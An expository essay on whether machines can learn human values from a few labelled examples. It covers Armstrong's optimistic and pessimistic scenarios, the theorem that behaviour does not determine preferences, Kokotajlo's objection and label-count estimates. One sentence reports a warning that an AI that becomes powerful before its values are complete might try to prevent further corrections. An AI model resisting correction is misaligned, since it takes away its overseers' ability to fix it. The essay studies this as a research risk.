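# The pessimistic scenario for learning human values from a few labelled examples

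## What the two scenarios say

Value learning is artificial intelligence research that aims to have machines infer what people want, mostly from their behaviour, so that nobody has to code it by hand. One persistent difficulty is that people act on false beliefs and make mistakes, and records of their behaviour don't show which actions were mistakes. In *Learning human preferences*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Stuart Armstrong (2020), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether a few labelled examples might be enough to solve this. People would label some examples as wants and others as mistakes, and the algorithm would learn the rest from what humanity has written about itself. Armstrong sketched an optimistic scenario in which this works and a pessimistic one in which it fails because people's wants, beliefs and mistakes are too entangled for a few examples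 to separate them.

### A pill that does not work

Suppose a woman takes a drug that most people know is ineffective. Steinhardt and Evans, who wrote about the pitfalls of inferring values from behaviour, offer three explanations. She may believe the drug works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may like the side-effects. Each explanation leads to a different view of what she wants, and so of what a helpful machine should do: tell her about the drug, hand her the right bottle, or leave her alone.

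Her *policy* is the full map from situations to what she does in them. It includes what she would do if the bottle stood on another shelf, or if a doctor told her that the drug was useless, so anyone who knew it could predict all her behaviour. Her *preferences* are what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, of the form "A prefers X to Y". In formal arguments, researchers write preferences as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Her *beliefs* are what she takes to be true about the world. Her *biases*, in Armstrong's definition, are the ways in which her choices differ from those of an unboundedly rational maximiser with the same preferences and beliefs. This definition is broader than the everyday one because it includes forgetfulness, slips of attention and lack of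 brainpower as well as prejudice.

Even here the boundaries are unclear. Reaching for the wrong bottle looks like a slip, and so a bias, but we could equally say she falsely believed she had the right one.

Watching her for longer would not settle what she wants. If she stopped taking the drug after being told that it does not work, the natural reading would be that she wanted a cure and had the facts wrong. But she might instead enjoy taking pills as long as nobody has spoken against them. Armstrong raises the same ambiguity about food: a person who eats when hungry may have a preference for eating that comes and goes with hunger, or a constant preference for eating-when-hungry. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the ambiguity is general, and that even an agent's full policy does not determine the preferences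 behind it.

Finding the right explanation would not answer every question about how to help. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) ends with the example of a man who smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health. The paper leaves open whether an AI should serve the want he has or the want he would have with better information. To ask that question about a particular smoker, one must first distinguish what he wants from what he believes.

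### Why the machine has to decide what was a mistake

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. The inverse problem is to find the reward function from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. An algorithm built on the assumption that a person's actions are optimal will treat every mistake as something the person wanted. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a man who walks to a café that has already closed. If the algorithm is built on the assumption that he knew everything relevant, it will infer that he wanted a walk. In another of their examples, a user who keeps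 forgetting her password appears to want to reset it.

They also ran the inference on a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. Under a model that assumed she was rational apart from random noise, six days of delay made it highly probable that finishing was worth less to her than the tedium. Under a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, which gives today's comfort far too much weight against tomorrow's reward, the probability that she did not care never became high. The data were the same in both cases, and the models differed only in their assumptions about her mistakes.

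A machine built to imitate people doesn't need a model of human error, because it can copy their mistakes along with everything else. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah contrasts imitation, which can at best match human performance, with learning what people care about well enough to do better for them than they could do themselves. Paul Christiano argued that the model of human error is the most important part of this second aim. A perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate that person perfectly. To do better, the machine must discard part of the person's policy, and it can't identify which part without a model of mistakes. Christiano stated the problem with every practical obstacle removed: given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, find any reasonable approximation to what that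 person wants. He thought that even this version was wide open.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, a *planner*, *p*, is a function that turns a reward function *R* into a policy π, and it contains all of a person's rationality and irrationality. A *decomposition* of the policy is any pair (*p*, *R*) for which *p*(*R*) = π. One decomposition of the pill-taker's policy pairs a reward for getting well with a planner that includes the false belief that a useless drug works. Another pairs a reward for the side-effects with a rational planner. False beliefs are part of the planner because the notation has no separate term for them; Armstrong added one for beliefs in 2020.

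### Labels and a library

If behaviour cannot pick out the right decomposition, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about a person's preferences, beliefs or biases that we cannot get from observing behaviour. They reasoned that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people constantly judge what others want and when they are acting foolishly, and their judgments often agree.

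In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) gave examples of the assumptions an algorithm would need. One is that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. An algorithm would have to get even this seemingly obvious assumption from somewhere. Other assumptions settle conflicts within one person, for instance by ranking moral values above tastes, or describe the person someone would like to be, free of unconscious prejudice. They judged that writing out the whole list by hand would be prohibitively complex. They concluded that a machine cannot learn human values from unlabelled behaviour alone and needs at least some data points that people have labelled.

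In the 2020 post, these data points make up a small *labelled set*, which Armstrong calls *D*. One of his sample entries marks a particular case of the anchoring bias (the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate) as a bias. Another is the general statement that people are at least weakly rational, and a third is that people often fail to think of courses of action they have never seen. Programmers who correct an algorithm's "obvious mistakes" are also adding to the set, whether or not they know it.

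Armstrong points out an apparent contradiction, since the small set *D* contains little information and separating preferences from the rest may require a lot. The extra information has to come from *D′*, a *text corpus* of psychology papers, Wikipedia, fiction and any other writing relevant to how people think and behave.

Text of this kind is useful only to a reader who can connect it with the things it describes, a condition that Gorman and Armstrong call *grounded knowledge*. In their example, someone asks a search engine whether to worry that their nose is still dripping after a fight last night. A service that tracks flu by counting searches for dripping noses might wrongly count this search as a case.

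### The optimistic scenario

People begin by labelling a few examples. From these the algorithm forms three rough categories, which Armstrong writes as preferences\*, beliefs\* and biases\*. The asterisks mark them as *learned categories*, which the algorithm has generalised from the examples and which may differ from what people mean by the words. In the optimistic scenario they differ little.

The rough categories then let the algorithm interpret the corpus. Until this point, a paper on human preferences has been just another piece of human behaviour, text that a good enough predictor could have foreseen someone typing. Once the algorithm has a fair idea of what a preference is, it can use the paper as information about preferences. It can also start to tell which sentences in the corpus are lies, metaphors or exaggerations.

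The algorithm then learns the rest from the corpus, which contains far more information about human wants and errors than any team could label. It uses this information to refine the categories it first used to interpret the corpus. With good categories and a particular person's policy, the algorithm can isolate what that person wants.

So the labels only have to be good enough to start a process that improves on them. The whole scenario depends on the middle step, where a crude grasp of three words lets the machine treat a library as testimony rather than just behaviour. Armstrong grants that this may feel likely. People can easily tell wants from errors in themselves and others, at least roughly, and it is easy to suppose that a machine would learn to do the same after a few hints.

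### The pessimistic scenario

The pessimistic scenario has the same labels and library, but the material that the labels describe is different. A few examples can teach a category if its members resemble one another more than they resemble things outside it, and Armstrong doubts that biases do. Racial bias, hindsight bias (the feeling that one knew it all along), the illusion of control and naive realism (the conviction that one sees the world just as it is) have little in common with each other or with anchoring. Anchoring, he argues, is formally very close to a taste. The brain also reuses its parts. The moral preference for purity, for instance, uses some of the machinery of disgust. If individual biases and preferences share machinery, looking for natural patterns in behaviour will not separate them. Armstrong expects that a standard statistical method such as principal component analysis,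 which finds the main directions in which data vary, would return components that each mix preferences, beliefs and biases.

The algorithm still forms three categories that fit the labelled examples, but they go wrong beyond those examples. Suppose the labels mark Alice's delay as a bias and the trust in the useless drug as a false belief, and the algorithm settles on a rule that fits both: when an act fails to achieve its apparent purpose, the person has made an error. An angler who fishes all day and puts every fish back would then count as making an error, and a machine trying to help him would keep his catch for him. If someone adds a label to say that fishing for its own sake is a preference, the algorithm makes an exception for pastimes. It would still wrongly count a widow as making an error when she sets a place at the table for her dead husband, because that isn't a pastime.

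Armstrong predicts this pattern. What the algorithm classifies as a preference may be a mixture of all three categories. Correcting it and adding examples helps a little, until it reaches an area without labels and makes large errors again, or encounters adversarial examples, which are inputs that happen to exploit the gap between its categories and the human ones.

The library can't help the algorithm either, because the algorithm was supposed to start learning from it only after the categories were roughly right. With poor categories, the algorithm keeps treating a psychology paper as behaviour, and learns nothing from it about how to distinguish what people want from the errors they make. Armstrong calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people write for readers who already share their assumptions about minds, and the algorithm lacks those assumptions.

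Gorman and Armstrong expect that programmers will in practice work by trial and error, adding assumptions, watching what the AI does and refining the assumptions. In the optimistic scenario this process can be short, because the AI can soon rely on the corpus instead of the programmers. In the pessimistic scenario the process has no obvious end, and Gorman and Armstrong warn that an AI that becomes powerful before it is complete might try to prevent further corrections.

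### Why a cleverer algorithm would not help

Armstrong argues that greater intelligence would not solve this problem. He points to AIXI, an idealised superintelligence that no real computer could run. If AIXI is given wrongly labelled pictures, or too few examples of the doubtful cases, it will misclassify images, because nothing in its input settles which of several possible sortings its teachers had in mind. Intelligence helps a learner find a sorting that fits the labels, but when several fit, more intelligence does not reveal which one people meant. Christiano similarly worried that, rather than reveal what a person really wants, progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question had never been well defined.

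The comparison shows that intelligence cannot replace missing labels, but not whether a few labels about wants and mistakes would be too few. If the three categories follow real divisions in the human mind, a clever learner might find them from very few labels. The claim that intelligence would not help therefore follows from assuming the pessimistic scenario and is not an independent reason to believe it.

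People manage the sorting without any labelled examples. Armstrong attributes this to theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and mistakes to others. But he argues that in the pessimistic scenario, theory of mind is itself entangled with the rest of the brain, so an algorithm would already need theory of mind to locate it there.

A different kind of data might help more than a better algorithm. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more heavily when they act than when they say what they prefer. If their preferences and beliefs are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. Martin thought this comparison would help somewhat even in the pessimistic scenario, but expected that some labels would still be necessary and said that how many fewer would be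 needed was an empirical question. The method depends on preferences and beliefs varying less than biases do between acting and approving, which looks like another normative assumption.

Armstrong describes both scenarios but proves neither, and his post contains no experiment. He wrote it to explain what the 2017 result means in practice, because he had found that readers took the result to be either irrelevant or a claim that nobody can really know anything. The post grew out of conversations with Rebecca Gorman, later his co-author, whom he thanks for framing the problem in terms of latent variables, the hidden quantities that one might extract from a policy. He bases the case for optimism on how easily people read each other, and on a good deal of what he calls hope. His evidence for pessimism is a short list of dissimilar biases and the observation that brains reuse their parts.

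## Theorems on separating preferences from biases

Both scenarios start from the claim that a person's full policy does not determine their preferences. A small example illustrates the two-line proof and the results built on it. When someone asks Nora each morning what she would like for dinner, she says salad, but each evening, with salad and cake on the table, she eats the cake.

People would explain this in different ways. Nora may want salad and give in when she sees the cake, or she may want cake and say salad because it sounds better. Her wants may also change during the day, so that she is right both times. A machine that plans her dinners should keep cake out of the house if she is giving in to temptation, but buy more of it if cake is what she wants.

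### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine is given a full description of Nora's surroundings and her whole policy π, so it has nothing more to learn from watching her. It then tries to decompose π into a planner *p* and a reward function *R*. Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. The proof takes *p* to be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

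Nora says "salad" in the morning and eats cake in the evening. A reward function that gives her one point for saying "cake" and one point for eating salad still fits this behaviour perfectly if we pair it with a planner that makes her say "salad" and eat cake regardless of what she wants.

Every morning Nora tells us what she wants, but her answer is one of the actions in π, and the machine could predict it without taking it to be true. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests assuming that what people say and what they do should mostly point to the same preferences, with rules for the cases where they don't. Nora is one of those cases, so the rules would determine what the machine concludes she wants, and it can't learn those rules from her behaviour.

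Experiments on Nora would not help either, because π already includes how she would respond if we locked the cake away or paid her to eat the salad. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of two other ambiguities. One is harmless, because doubling all of a person's rewards doesn't change the order of their preferences. The other arises when someone acts optimally in a single environment, and observing them in enough different environments removes it. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains even if we observe the person in every environment, because it comes from not knowing how rational the person is.

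They also put the point in terms of probability. To judge how well "Nora wants salad" explains her behaviour, we need to know how likely a person who wants salad is to eat cake every night. That depends on how common weakness of will is, which is a question about planners:

P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) P(*p*), summed over all planners *p*.

The left-hand side is undefined without P(*p*), a prior probability for each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further assumption.

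### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose the machine serves dinner itself, and Nora's reward is 1 for the food she wants and −1 for the other. *Regret* is the reward the best possible policy would have earned minus the reward the machine's policy earned. If the machine serves cake when she wanted salad, its regret is 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, it earns 0 on average where it could have earned 1, so its regret is 1 whichever food she wants, and no other rule can guarantee a lower regret.

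The general bound has the same form. For any policy π that the machine might follow,

max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*)).

Whatever the machine does, it can't rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst possible for any policy. Each reward function *R* has an opposite, −*R*, and the machine's reward under −*R* is the negative of its reward under *R*. Its regrets under the two functions therefore add up to the difference between the best and worst outcomes, so at least one of them must be half that difference or more.

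Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this bound in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their own reward. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that extending the bound to preferences had taken little work, and that the paper's main contribution was what it showed about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann found that contrived decompositions, such as those with a planner that ignores its input, are about as simple as any. This is surprising because we can usually get around No Free Lunch theorems, such as Theorem 1, by preferring simple explanations to contrived ones (Occam's razor).

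They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three degenerate decompositions directly from the policy π. The first pairs a planner that always returns π with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The second pairs a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The third negates both the planner and the reward function of the second. A negated planner does with *R* what the original would do with −*R*, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). The two negations therefore cancel, and the behaviour stays the same.

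The same double negation works on any decomposition, including the one people would endorse. Suppose Nora wants salad and sincerely says so, but in the evening she reaches for the sweeter food regardless of what she wants. All five decompositions below produce exactly her behaviour.

| Decomposition | What Nora wants | How she acts on it | What a machine serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|---|
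| Endorsed, (*p*, *R*) | To eat salad, and to say so | Speaks sincerely, then reaches for the sweeter food | Serve salad |
| Negated, (−*p*, −*R*) | To eat cake, and to say so | Says the opposite of what she wants, then reaches for the sweeter food | Serve cake |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Says "salad" and eats cake by rote | Anything at all |
| Greedy | To say "salad" and eat cake | Perfectly rationally | Keep her doing what she does |
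| Anti-greedy | To avoid saying "salad" and eating cake | Always picks the worst option | Stop her doing what she does |

The negated Nora seems realistic when the example includes only two foods, but she would not seem realistic over a whole life. She would want illness, poverty and toothache, and would consistently plan so badly that she failed to get them.

The greedy decomposition is an extreme form of the view that people always want what they do. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that has all the world's video feeds and social science and can predict people perfectly. According to the post, this AI could still conclude that humans are fully rational, and it would not be wrong.

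These decompositions are simple because a short extension to the program that prints the simplest decomposition fitting Nora can produce each of them. For the indifferent decomposition, the extended program runs the planner on the reward function, which gives π, and then prints "the planner that always returns π" together with a reward of zero. The extra steps are short and don't depend on how complicated Nora is. If they add at most *c* to the length of the program, the indifferent decomposition is within *c* of the simplest one. The same argument covers the greedy and anti-greedy decompositions. Negating both halves of the endorsed decomposition also adds at most *c*, so simplicity is barely any help in telling what Nora wants from its exact opposite.

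The argument requires a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these extra steps are short. We could invent an unreasonable language in which the single character 0 stands for the endorsed decomposition of Nora's policy and every other decomposition takes millions of characters. The simplest decomposition would then be the right one, but we could only design this language if we already knew which decomposition was right. Nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann settle for one whose *c* seems intuitively low.

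Other measures of simplicity do little better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each of the three degenerate decompositions has one trivially simple half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not a mixture in which Nora speaks by rote in the mornings and, in the evenings, wants exactly what she does. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing an earlier post by Armstrong on the same result, cautions that the main proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He finds it suggestive for regularisation, the methods machine-learning systems use to favour simpler models, but says it does not clearly extend to them.

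### The step without a proof

The proofs show only that the degenerate decompositions are close to the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann's informal summary of the theorem goes further and says they are *simpler* than the decomposition people would endorse. But the endorsed decomposition might itself be the simplest, and then a machine that started with the shortest programs would find it first. Ruling this out requires showing that the endorsed decomposition is much more complex than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as Conjecture 9 and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

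It gives three reasons. First, human irrationality is full of detail that any decomposition has to quantify. For Nora, it would have to state how strongly the sight of cake affects her and whether, and by how much, being tired makes the effect worse. Second, judgments of rationality depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's assessments of their own values shift with the order of the questions. An endorsed decomposition therefore contains information about the person who endorses it as well as about Nora. Third, philosophers and economists have long tried, without success, to find a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

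In their first submission, Armstrong and Mindermann made this claim an assumption of a theorem. A reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, and noted that it became stronger as a certain constant grew and that the paper gave no upper limit for that constant. The reviewer found the explanation in their reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that all three arguments fall short because they support the view that the endorsed decomposition is complex, but not that it is more complex than the simplest way of producing the policy. The human brain is huge and messy, so the simplest way may be complex too. He proposed the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the endorsed decomposition *is* the simplest way to generate the policy. If so, each degenerate decomposition contains the endorsed one. For example, "the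 planner that always returns π" has to produce π somehow, and the shortest way would be to compute what a weak-willed person who wants salad would do. The degenerate decomposition would then be a little longer than the endorsed one, and Occam's razor would correctly favor the endorsed one.

He also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, and those have degenerate versions as well. In one, the initial conditions are an empty void and the only law is that everything that actually happens then happens. Philosophers have puzzled over the universe for even longer than over human motives, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

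In physics, though, a degenerate theory may do no harm. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could distinguish the two theories, and either would work for making predictions. But two accounts of Nora that predict the same behaviour can attribute different preferences to her, which can lead to very different dinners if a machine acts on them. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different. Under a theory that consists of an empty void and a single all-purpose law, posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. So physics needs the right decomposition too, and people trust Occam's razor to find it.

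Armstrong agreed that the formal argument about the degenerate decompositions was much stronger than the argument that the endorsed one is complex. To strengthen the second argument, he introduced a *bias function*, which measures how far the person's action falls short of the best one in each situation. The indifferent and greedy decompositions find no shortfall anywhere, and the anti-greedy one finds the same shortfall everywhere. The endorsed decomposition implies a complicated bias function with a different value in almost every situation. A program that produces the endorsed decomposition therefore contains enough information for both the policy and the bias function. He compared it to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures, which has to be larger than a file that unpacks into only the first, unless the second is easy to compute from the first.

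Kokotajlo replied that this assumed what it was meant to prove. If his hypothesis holds, the shortest program for Nora's behaviour already contains her wants and her weaknesses, so the bias function adds almost nothing to its length. Armstrong accepted that someone might find a simple way to compute the bias function from the policy, but he said the claim needed support, and that the fact that nobody had yet found one was evidence against it. The exchange ended there, and Conjecture 9 has been neither proved nor disproved.

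Even if the hypothesis were true, it would not solve the whole problem. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If negating both halves of a decomposition adds ten bits, the reading in which Nora wants the opposite of everything she does want stays about a thousandth as probable as the endorsed one, however much data the machine collects. Kokotajlo did not believe the hypothesis himself. He suspected that better theories of the brain would divide it into many components, none of them simply a planner or a reward function, and that people would then have to argue over which components a machine should respect and which it should try to improve on.

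### More information than behaviour holds

In a later summary of his case, Armstrong argued that human preferences and biases together contain more information than human behaviour does, even if we know the full policy. Inferring them from behaviour therefore requires extra information, which normative assumptions supply.

Nora's policy takes two bits to describe, one for the word she says and one for the food she eats. A verdict on whether each was a mistake takes two more. Her behaviour is compatible with any combination of verdicts, so observing it gives us only two of the four bits.

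With so few situations the count is easy, but for a whole life it depends on the point that Kokotajlo disputed. If a short rule computes the verdicts from the policy, the extra information is only as long as the rule. For example, her full policy includes her answer to every question, so a program given that policy could look up how she would reply to "Was that a mistake?" after each thing she does. This short program would produce a complicated bias function.

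Armstrong and Mindermann foresaw this move and objected that a person's view of their own rationality changes with their history and with how one puts the question. Nora would probably call last night's cake a mistake at breakfast, but she might not while eating it. So the rule also has to specify when to ask, who asks and in what words. Conjecture 9 looks doubtful if a few lines are enough for this, and right if the specification keeps growing as new situations come up.

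Armstrong thought the missing information might be short to state. He suggested that if an AI already understood human concepts, it might be enough to tell it that a certain collection of psychology research is roughly true. One commenter doubted that even a reader with that understanding would draw the right assumptions from the research.

### Theorems that assume more about the planner

Most later work starts by restricting the planner, which makes much of the reward function recoverable. Suppose that Nora is *noisily rational*, meaning that she chooses better options more often than worse ones according to a known formula. Suppose also that we know what her actions lead to and how much she discounts the future. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that her behaviour then determines her reward function up to *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus when she arrives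 in a situation and takes it back, adjusted for the delay, when she leaves. These bonuses cancel out along any path, so they never affect which path is better. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions, and adds that rewards are also undetermined wherever her behaviour has no chance of taking her.

The remaining unknowns in this case are mostly harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by a positive scale factor, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. A machine that uses the right noisily rational model therefore learns a reward function that ranks policies as Nora's does.

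This holds only as long as her surroundings stay the same. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability always fits such data perfectly. This is a noisy version of the claim that Nora wants to do whatever she does. This reward predicts her current evenings as well as her true reward function would, but the two can give different predictions once the rules of her world change, so experiments that change her environment may tell them apart. If we know the reward instead, for example because a player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, we can use behaviour to infer the player's beliefs.

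These results all depend on having the right planner. Skalse and Abate also worked out which mistakes about the planner a learner can tolerate. With finitely many situations and actions and unlimited data, a wrong model of a person is safe only if, for every reward function, the person behaves as the model would under a harmlessly altered version of that function. Suppose Nora wants salad but usually eats cake because she is weak-willed. A noisily rational person who ate the same way would want cake, which is not a harmless variation on wanting salad, so a machine that assumes noisy rationality gets her preferences wrong.

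Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that even a very mild error in the model of behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies identically. Their result is a reason to doubt that roughly right categories are good enough to act on. However, they analysed a learner with a fixed model, whereas in Armstrong's optimistic scenario the algorithm keeps revising its categories as it reads.

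*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) leaves part of the planner unknown, and the ambiguity returns. It models a person who chooses between pairs of options. The log-odds of choosing one option over the other equal the difference in value, multiplied by how much attention the person pays to it, plus a default pull towards one option. If Nora chose cake over salad on nine evenings out of ten, the log-odds would be about 2.2. She might value cake 2.2 units more than salad, pay full attention and have no default. She might also pay full attention and value salad one unit more, but have a default pull of 3.2 towards cake. Or she might pay no attention and act entirely on a default of 2.2. Observing more evenings would make the estimate of 2.2 more precise, but would not distinguish between these explanations. If we assume that she has no default, it follows that she prefers cake, though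 not by how much. That conclusion depends on the assumption and may be wrong.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) has a similar theorem for people who learn by trial and error which of several options gives the best results, but who see those results distorted by a fixed bias. For every biased person, there is another possible world in which an unbiased person would take the same actions. The theorem applies to observers who see only the actions. The paper leaves open whether passive observation could identify a bias that changes with the person's beliefs.

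Even a very long diary might not help to separate a person's preferences from their biases. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two worlds in which a person leaves the same records but prefers different actions. Any method that relies on the records alone gives the same answers in both worlds, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The paper stresses that this does not make it impossible to learn someone's preferences, because the result applies only if the records would be the same in both worlds.

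Some of these papers recommend intervening instead of only watching, while for Armstrong and Mindermann no experiment on behaviour can help. These views are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. If we already know the form of Nora's planner, an experiment can measure the parts that we don't know. Armstrong and Mindermann assume no form, so the outcome of an experiment is just one more action to explain with a planner.

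### Undetermined is not the same as entangled

None of these theorems establishes the pessimistic scenario, because they concern a separate question, and the answer to either can be yes without the other. The theorems concern whether the decomposition is *undetermined*, meaning that behaviour fits more than one. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are *entangled*, meaning that the natural parts of a person's mind, or the natural patterns in their behaviour, each mix all three.

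Armstrong introduces the problem with an agent so simple that it has nothing to entangle. It presses one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses another until somebody flips the switch back. We know its whole program, but the program is consistent with three readings. The agent may want the first button pressed, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may want the second pressed, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change what it wants, and it is rational throughout. Because the program has so few parts, the single label "the switch is coercion" would exclude the other two readings.

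Suppose instead that Nora's brain has a single craving signal that makes cake taste better and also makes her care less about tomorrow. Suppose also that we have agreed on an exact formula for how much of this signal counts as a preference and how much as a bias, and have done the same for the rest of her mind. These formulas fully determine the decomposition into preferences and biases. But an algorithm that looked for natural patterns would find one signal where we distinguish a preference from a bias, and a few labelled examples from her evenings would be a poor way to teach it the formula.

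Entanglement would also matter if an algorithm could look inside the brain. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. Either she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will, or she wants to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each, and a reader can see from the code whether she is judging by the cards or by her opponent's confidence. This works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest. For a person, we would have to find out what the parts of the brain represent, and if each part did several jobs at once, we might not be able to label them clearly.

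Theorem 1 can't favour either scenario, because both accept it. Conjecture 9 is more relevant to the dispute. If the endorsed decomposition needs a great deal of information beyond the policy, a few labels could not contain all of it. But the labels might only need to show the algorithm how to use what people have written about themselves. An instruction for finding information can be much shorter than the information itself, just as a catalogue number is much shorter than the book it identifies. The pessimistic scenario requires that no short instruction works, and supporting that would take evidence about how minds, or the algorithms that learn from them, divide things up. Kokotajlo's guess that the brain has many parts and no clean division into planner and reward would be such evidence if someone confirmed it, but in the exchange with Armstrong it was an aside about theories that nobody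 had yet.

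## How many labels would be needed, and what each scenario predicts

Armstrong does not say how many labels count as "a few". Assigning invented numbers to the two scenarios shows how far apart they are and leads to testable predictions.

### From 3 bits to 317

In a simplified model, human behaviour comes in 200 kinds, such as eating when hungry, taking a drug that doesn't work, or offering more for a house after hearing a large number. Each kind is either a preference, a belief or a bias. A single real act usually involves all three, but the simplification lets us count the information needed to sort the kinds, measured in bits. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

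In the easiest case, the 200 kinds already fall into three natural groups, and an algorithm can find these groups in unlabelled behaviour. It then needs labels only to learn which name belongs to which group. There are six ways to assign three names to three groups, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. Two labels are enough if they come from different groups, because the third name must then belong to the remaining group.

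In the hardest case, the kinds have nothing in common, so each needs its own verdict. Choosing among the possible sets of verdicts takes 200 × log₂ 3, or about 317 bits, and each label supplies at most 1.6 bits. Twenty labels leave 180 kinds undecided. If the algorithm guesses on those and the categories are equally common, it will be right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent with no labels. If the examples to label are picked at random, some kinds will be labelled more than once, so covering every kind would take nearly 1,200 labels on average.

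Statisticians have studied the easy case as *semi-supervised learning*, or learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) analyses a method that finds *K* groups in the unlabelled data and uses the labels only to name them. The number of labels it needs grows roughly as *K* log *K*, much like the number of random stickers one must buy to complete an album of *K* stickers. Castelli and Cover had shown in 1995 that with two known groups, the error rate approaches the lowest possible exponentially fast as labels are added. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of such results, calls Castelli and Cover's setting quite restrictive.

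Dan and colleagues allowed for the possibility that natural groups don't match the categories that people care about. Suppose that each of three groups is 60 per cent one category and 20 per cent each of the other two. A handful of labels is enough to name the groups correctly, but an algorithm that gives every member of a group the same name will still be wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the mixture is 40, 35 and 25 per cent, guaranteeing correct names by majority vote takes about sixty times as many labels, and the algorithm is then right only 40 per cent of the time. In Armstrong's entangled mind, the groups would likewise be easy to find but would mix all three categories.

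Whether unlabelled data help at all also depends on how the categories arise. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* describes one process for generating data in which they can't help, and a method that works when the process is reversed. Roughly, unlabelled data help when the category produces the data, as a disease produces symptoms, but not when somebody assigns the category afterwards, as an examiner grades an essay. If biases are mechanisms in the head, they leave traces in behaviour that an algorithm might find. But if "bias" is a judgement that observers make about behaviour, an algorithm can't learn from behaviour alone, however much it has, which behaviour they would call biased.

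### When one label settles many kinds

The information needed is probably between 3 and 317 bits. Suppose the 200 kinds form twelve families, and nearly all members of a family share a verdict. Twelve well-chosen labels would then be enough to predict the verdict for almost every kind. If ten kinds are exceptions, the algorithm is right about 95 per cent of the time, but finding those exceptions could require labelling all 200 kinds. The number of labels needed therefore depends heavily on how many errors are tolerable.

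Psychologists have proposed families of this sort. *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* (Oeberst and Imhoff, 2023) traces 17 biases to six basic beliefs, combined with a general tendency to process information to fit what one already believes. The belief "my experience is a reasonable reference", for example, would explain why people overestimate both how much others notice them and how widely others share their opinions. If Oeberst and Imhoff are right, six labels might be enough to cover all 17 biases. Another of the six beliefs, "I make correct assessments of the world", closely resembles naive realism, which Armstrong lists as a bias unlike the others.

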